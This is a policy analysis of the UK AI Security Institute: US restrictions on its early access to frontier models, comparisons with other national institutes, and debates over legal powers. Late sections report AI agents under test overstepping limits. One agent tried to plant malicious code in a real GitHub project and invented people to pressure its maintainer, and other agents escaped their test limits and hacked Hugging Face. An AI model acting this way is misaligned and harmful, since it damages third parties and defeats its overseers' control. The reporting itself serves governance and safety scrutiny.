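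Two years later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement.

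Two later decisions by the American government put that access at risk. In early June the White House issued an executive order under which the government would preview the most powerful models before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Access later returned, but the companies had learned that the American government was prepared to use its export powers against them.

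In early September, Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had released a model without submitting it to the British institute. The institute tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, that same week.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the United States had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and to go first "because they're American companies".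 The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument is reasonable. If a model can find vulnerabilities in American networks, the government would want to fix them before more people have the model. The argument from nationality is different because it would also apply to a harmless model. Even if this was the policy for every new model, British testers still had access to Astra a few weeks earlier.

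The White House was asking for a delay, which can defeat the purpose of pre-release testing. If British testers have to wait for an American review, the model may be on sale before they begin. In 2024 the institutes had only a limited period with each model before its release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Ross Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had launched several new models on 22 September, two days before the Politico story.

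The British government responded mildly in public. An official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model. Earlier in the month the Cabinet Office had said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied for the decision to be reversed, according to a Telegraph account summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

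The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the lobbying had worked and that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The only source for the reversal is therefore the Telegraph's report, though it is plausible. Narayan did not soften his position in return and was due to warn in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

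The memorandum did not help Britain in any of this, because it covers cooperation between the two institutes, whereas the White House had made its request to companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute's first three years highly effective, but write that its reliance on early access to models has been under threat. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, calls the arrangement a "system of patronage" that depends on American companies and, officials suspected even before the Politico story, on the American government.

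The dependence on the American government is harder to remove. Parliament could require companies to submit any model they want to sell in Britain, but it could not make them send an unreleased model abroad if American export law forbade it.

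## Did later institutes follow the British design, and should they have?

Governments that founded institutes after Japan's could study three earlier examples. Most copied the name and the advisory role. Hardly any hired a new team of testers from the AI laboratories and put it close to the head of government, which is what had set Britain apart in 2023.

### Singapore, the European Union, India and Germany

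In May 2024, Singapore made an existing research centre its AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, had received state funding since 2022. This was quick and cheap because the government did not have to build a staff from nothing. But a university centre probably has less political influence than a ministry when it asks a company for an unreleased model.

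The Singapore AI Safety Institute also has its own view of what to test. Its *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that a test should fit the setting in which people will use the system, including its purpose and audience, and should resemble what real users do. A bank's chatbot has a specific setting, which a newly developed model does not yet have. This approach suits Singapore, which uses far more AI systems than it builds.

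The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024. The office evaluates advanced models much as the national institutes do, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, require access to it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the British taskforce existed, so this approach did not come from Britain.

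It is too early to say whether legal power gets testers better access than goodwill does. Anthropic voluntarily gave the British institute access to Mythos in April 2026, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules on such models until that August.

In September 2024, during a debate about what kind of body India needed, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued for a different kind from Britain's. In January 2025 the government announced a "hub and spoke" institute, in which universities and other partners take on projects in areas such as bias, privacy and deepfake detection, none of which require early access to a frontier model.

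Germany came last, so it could learn from other countries' mistakes. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute, using the name Britain had adopted in 2025. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, reports that a public debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against German banks drew wider attention to the issue. In September four cities were competing to host the institute, and the government had still not settled the institute's powers or its relationship with other agencies.

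Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants a research body that studies only the threats frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics, and AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing. Britain's remit moved from something like the broader position towards the narrower one between 2023 and 2025, so both sides can cite a British precedent.

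The other five later members of the international network vary just as much:

| Country | Host body | Remit | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (2024) | Federal industry department | Research on advanced AI risks, and testing | None |
| France (2025) | Existing agencies, steered by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | Evaluation, national security, support for regulators | None of its own |
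| South Korea (2024) | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | Evaluation, research and policy | None; the science ministry enforces the country's AI law |
| Australia (announced 2025) | Federal industry department | Testing, and advice to government and regulators | None |
| Kenya (joined the network in 2024) | Government representatives; no separate institute when it joined | Participation in the network's shared work | None |

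Most of the apparent agreement with Britain in the last column proves little, because a government without an AI law has no powers to give its testers. South Korea is more informative because it has such a law and still kept its testers separate from the officials who enforce it. France put its institute close to the prime minister, as Britain had, but built it from existing agencies and gave it no separate legal identity.

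### What the network has spread

In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, although several did not yet have one. The American government hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. Kenya had joined by then, but Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul statement, were not among the ten members.

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and removed "safety" from the network's name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, linked the change to the earlier renaming of the British and American institutes. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented it as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time.

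The coordinator's main task was to turn the members' discussions into written guidance. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed in San Diego on a set of principles:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and estimate the uncertainty of their results.
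- They should check records of what the model did, to catch faults in the test itself.
- They should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from one to another.

Most of this is ordinary good science, but the 2024 pilot with Llama had shown that even friendly institutes could get different scores when they neglected some of it. The members left harder questions open: whether every evaluation needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm), how much evaluators can publish without helping others reproduce a dangerous capability, and how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models.

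The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. It had the same ten members as before, which did not include India or Germany. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that the first guidance document was complete. That document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated evaluation of large language models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that in these tests software, often another language model, scores each answer without direct human judgement.

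Britain led the drafting, and Australia contributed through its own institute. NIST writes that the San Diego consensus reflected much of the American institute's existing work, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. Canada, France, Singapore and the EU AI Office each wrote on evaluation practice for a shared series, which included Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The network mostly spreads a way of testing, and a government could adopt all of it without organising its testers as Britain does.

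British help to individual institutes is easier to trace. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, the British testing software. At the 2026 Seoul meeting, the British institute demonstrated its new Engineering Playbook to the other members. Britain signed a partnership with Canada in May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute opened, and a memorandum on AI safety with Singapore that November. The Canadian agreement is better evidence of influence on an institute's founding, because Singapore already had an institute when it signed.

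### Is Britain "the model"?

*AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), a policy database entry by an OECD analyst, gives the most sweeping answer, that the British institute "served as the model" for those of the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The entry offers no evidence for any of the six, though others will probably repeat the claim because the OECD is a respected source. It also dates the 2025 renaming to January instead of February, and describes the change as a broadening of the mandate, although the government had said the institute would no longer focus on bias.

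Cavanaugh and Camilleri make the claim more carefully, writing that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, "often with UK assistance", and partly in recognition of the British institute's success. Britain did help some of them, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't say which. Their source for the number ten is the British government's announcement of the network in May 2024, when the members had agreed to cooperate but several had no institute. The timing also weakens the point about success, since Japan opened its institute before the British one had published any test results.

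The opposite view is that these bodies share little beyond a label. Wählisch lists institutes in eleven jurisdictions and notes their "variety of different approaches and structures". The cases above support him, since a university centre, a federation of French agencies and an enforcement office in Brussels do not follow one design. Still, the shared label gave officials in very different organisations a reason to meet, and they have now agreed on written guidance for one kind of test.

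Many governments may not have been able to copy the British institute even if they had wanted to. It persuades specialists to work for less than the private sector pays, and the leading developers show it unreleased models, which few governments can expect. A smaller country can download Inspect for free, but that doesn't give it access to unreleased models.

Even a well-staffed institute can get this work badly wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, as Wählisch recounts, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and were not actively monitoring them. To its credit, the institute found the problem itself,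 disclosed it and set out to change its practices. But a new institute with a tenth of the staff should think hard before running such tests. For most countries, Singapore's work on systems already in use looks like a better investment than a small imitation of the British laboratory.

### Remit, standards and closeness to companies

Critics of a narrow remit point out that AI already harms people in ways unrelated to bioweapons or loss of control. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026).

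Defenders of a narrow institute reply that specialists in frontier models are scarce, and that an institute that studies everything will study nothing well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, even though they want the institute to take on new work supporting private testing firms. This is a good argument for a narrow institute if somebody else deals with the issues it leaves out. The human rights committee doubts that anyone in Britain does so adequately and proposes a new regulator, which would leave the institute free to specialise.

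An institute that publishes its own guidance may also duplicate the work of formal bodies that already write AI standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization, or leave companies unsure which to follow. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) addresses this concern by describing its guidance as an earlier stage that could "later inform formal technical standards". That seems right for methods that change every few months, because it makes little sense to standardise a test before anyone knows whether it works.

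In Germany, the overlap would be harder to avoid. Germany already has a Federal Office for Information Security and a Federal Network Agency, and the EU AI Office has the legal power to evaluate the same models. Wählisch argues that a new institute "needs a job of its own". If the German government can't name one, it might do better to lend its experts to the AI Office.

A more serious complaint is that an institute that relies on companies for voluntary access has a reason not to offend them. Wählisch adds that companies can mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found, or whether the testers thought the company had done enough about it. Readers may then take the testing as a sign of approval, although the British government said in 2023 that its evaluations did not signify approval.

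However, public criticism does not always end cooperation. Anthropic kept giving the British and American institutes access to its models after they publicly reported in 2024 that they could get past its safeguards. This is only one case, and the British institute may still soften some of its findings.

Concerns about people moving between government and industry are harder to answer. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she objected that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Her complaint concerned ARIA, not the institute, but any institute that recruits from the laboratories faces the same problem, since its staff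 may have worked for the companies they test and may hope to do so again. Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce the risk, but a government that banned such recruits altogether would lose most of the people able to do the tests.

### Does the institute need legal powers?

Wählisch thinks the main lesson for Germany is that exposing a risk does not remove it, since the British institute can only advise. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can order a correction, when testers must bring in other agencies, and when the public should be told.

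British politicians argued over much the same gap throughout the autumn of 2026. In her letter, Onwurah also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, after several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Narayan was unenthusiastic at first, telling the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and claiming that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, but this falls well short of a ban on developing the model.

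By 12 October the minister's tone had changed. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though he said the government would not rely on law alone. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for expertise, but it also counts against him, because the AI Security Institute has no right to enter a laboratory without the owner's permission, a power the factory inspectors had over mills.

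The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. The institute kept out of the argument, writing that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

The government tabled an amendment to the bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own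 tests and punish those that refused.

Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on foreign models and so must not drive them away. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures are less alarming than she suggests, because Britain had no frontier AI law that could have caused its 7%. The extra four points in the EU may reflect the AI Act, and a government might reasonably accept an increase of that size in return for reliable testing.

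Her objection about process is stronger, and so is the practical difficulty that most leading developers are in the United States and China. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that these firms are beyond Britain's jurisdiction but still listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Four bear directly on the institute's work: Britain has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to stop a release.

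The committee wrote that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. It did not conclude that the testers should become the regulator. Separating the two roles seems sensible, because researchers can report what a model does without also having to defend a decision to ban it, and a separate authority can act on their findings. Britain set up the research body in 2023 but put off creating an authority to act on its findings, so a country that copied only the institute would have copied an incomplete system.

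The institute most needs access to models that nobody outside the laboratory has used yet, and the October amendment might not provide it. As Smith explains the clause, it could cover a developer as a critical supplier when an energy company or data centre uses the developer's model. That route would not seem to cover a model before a customer uses it.
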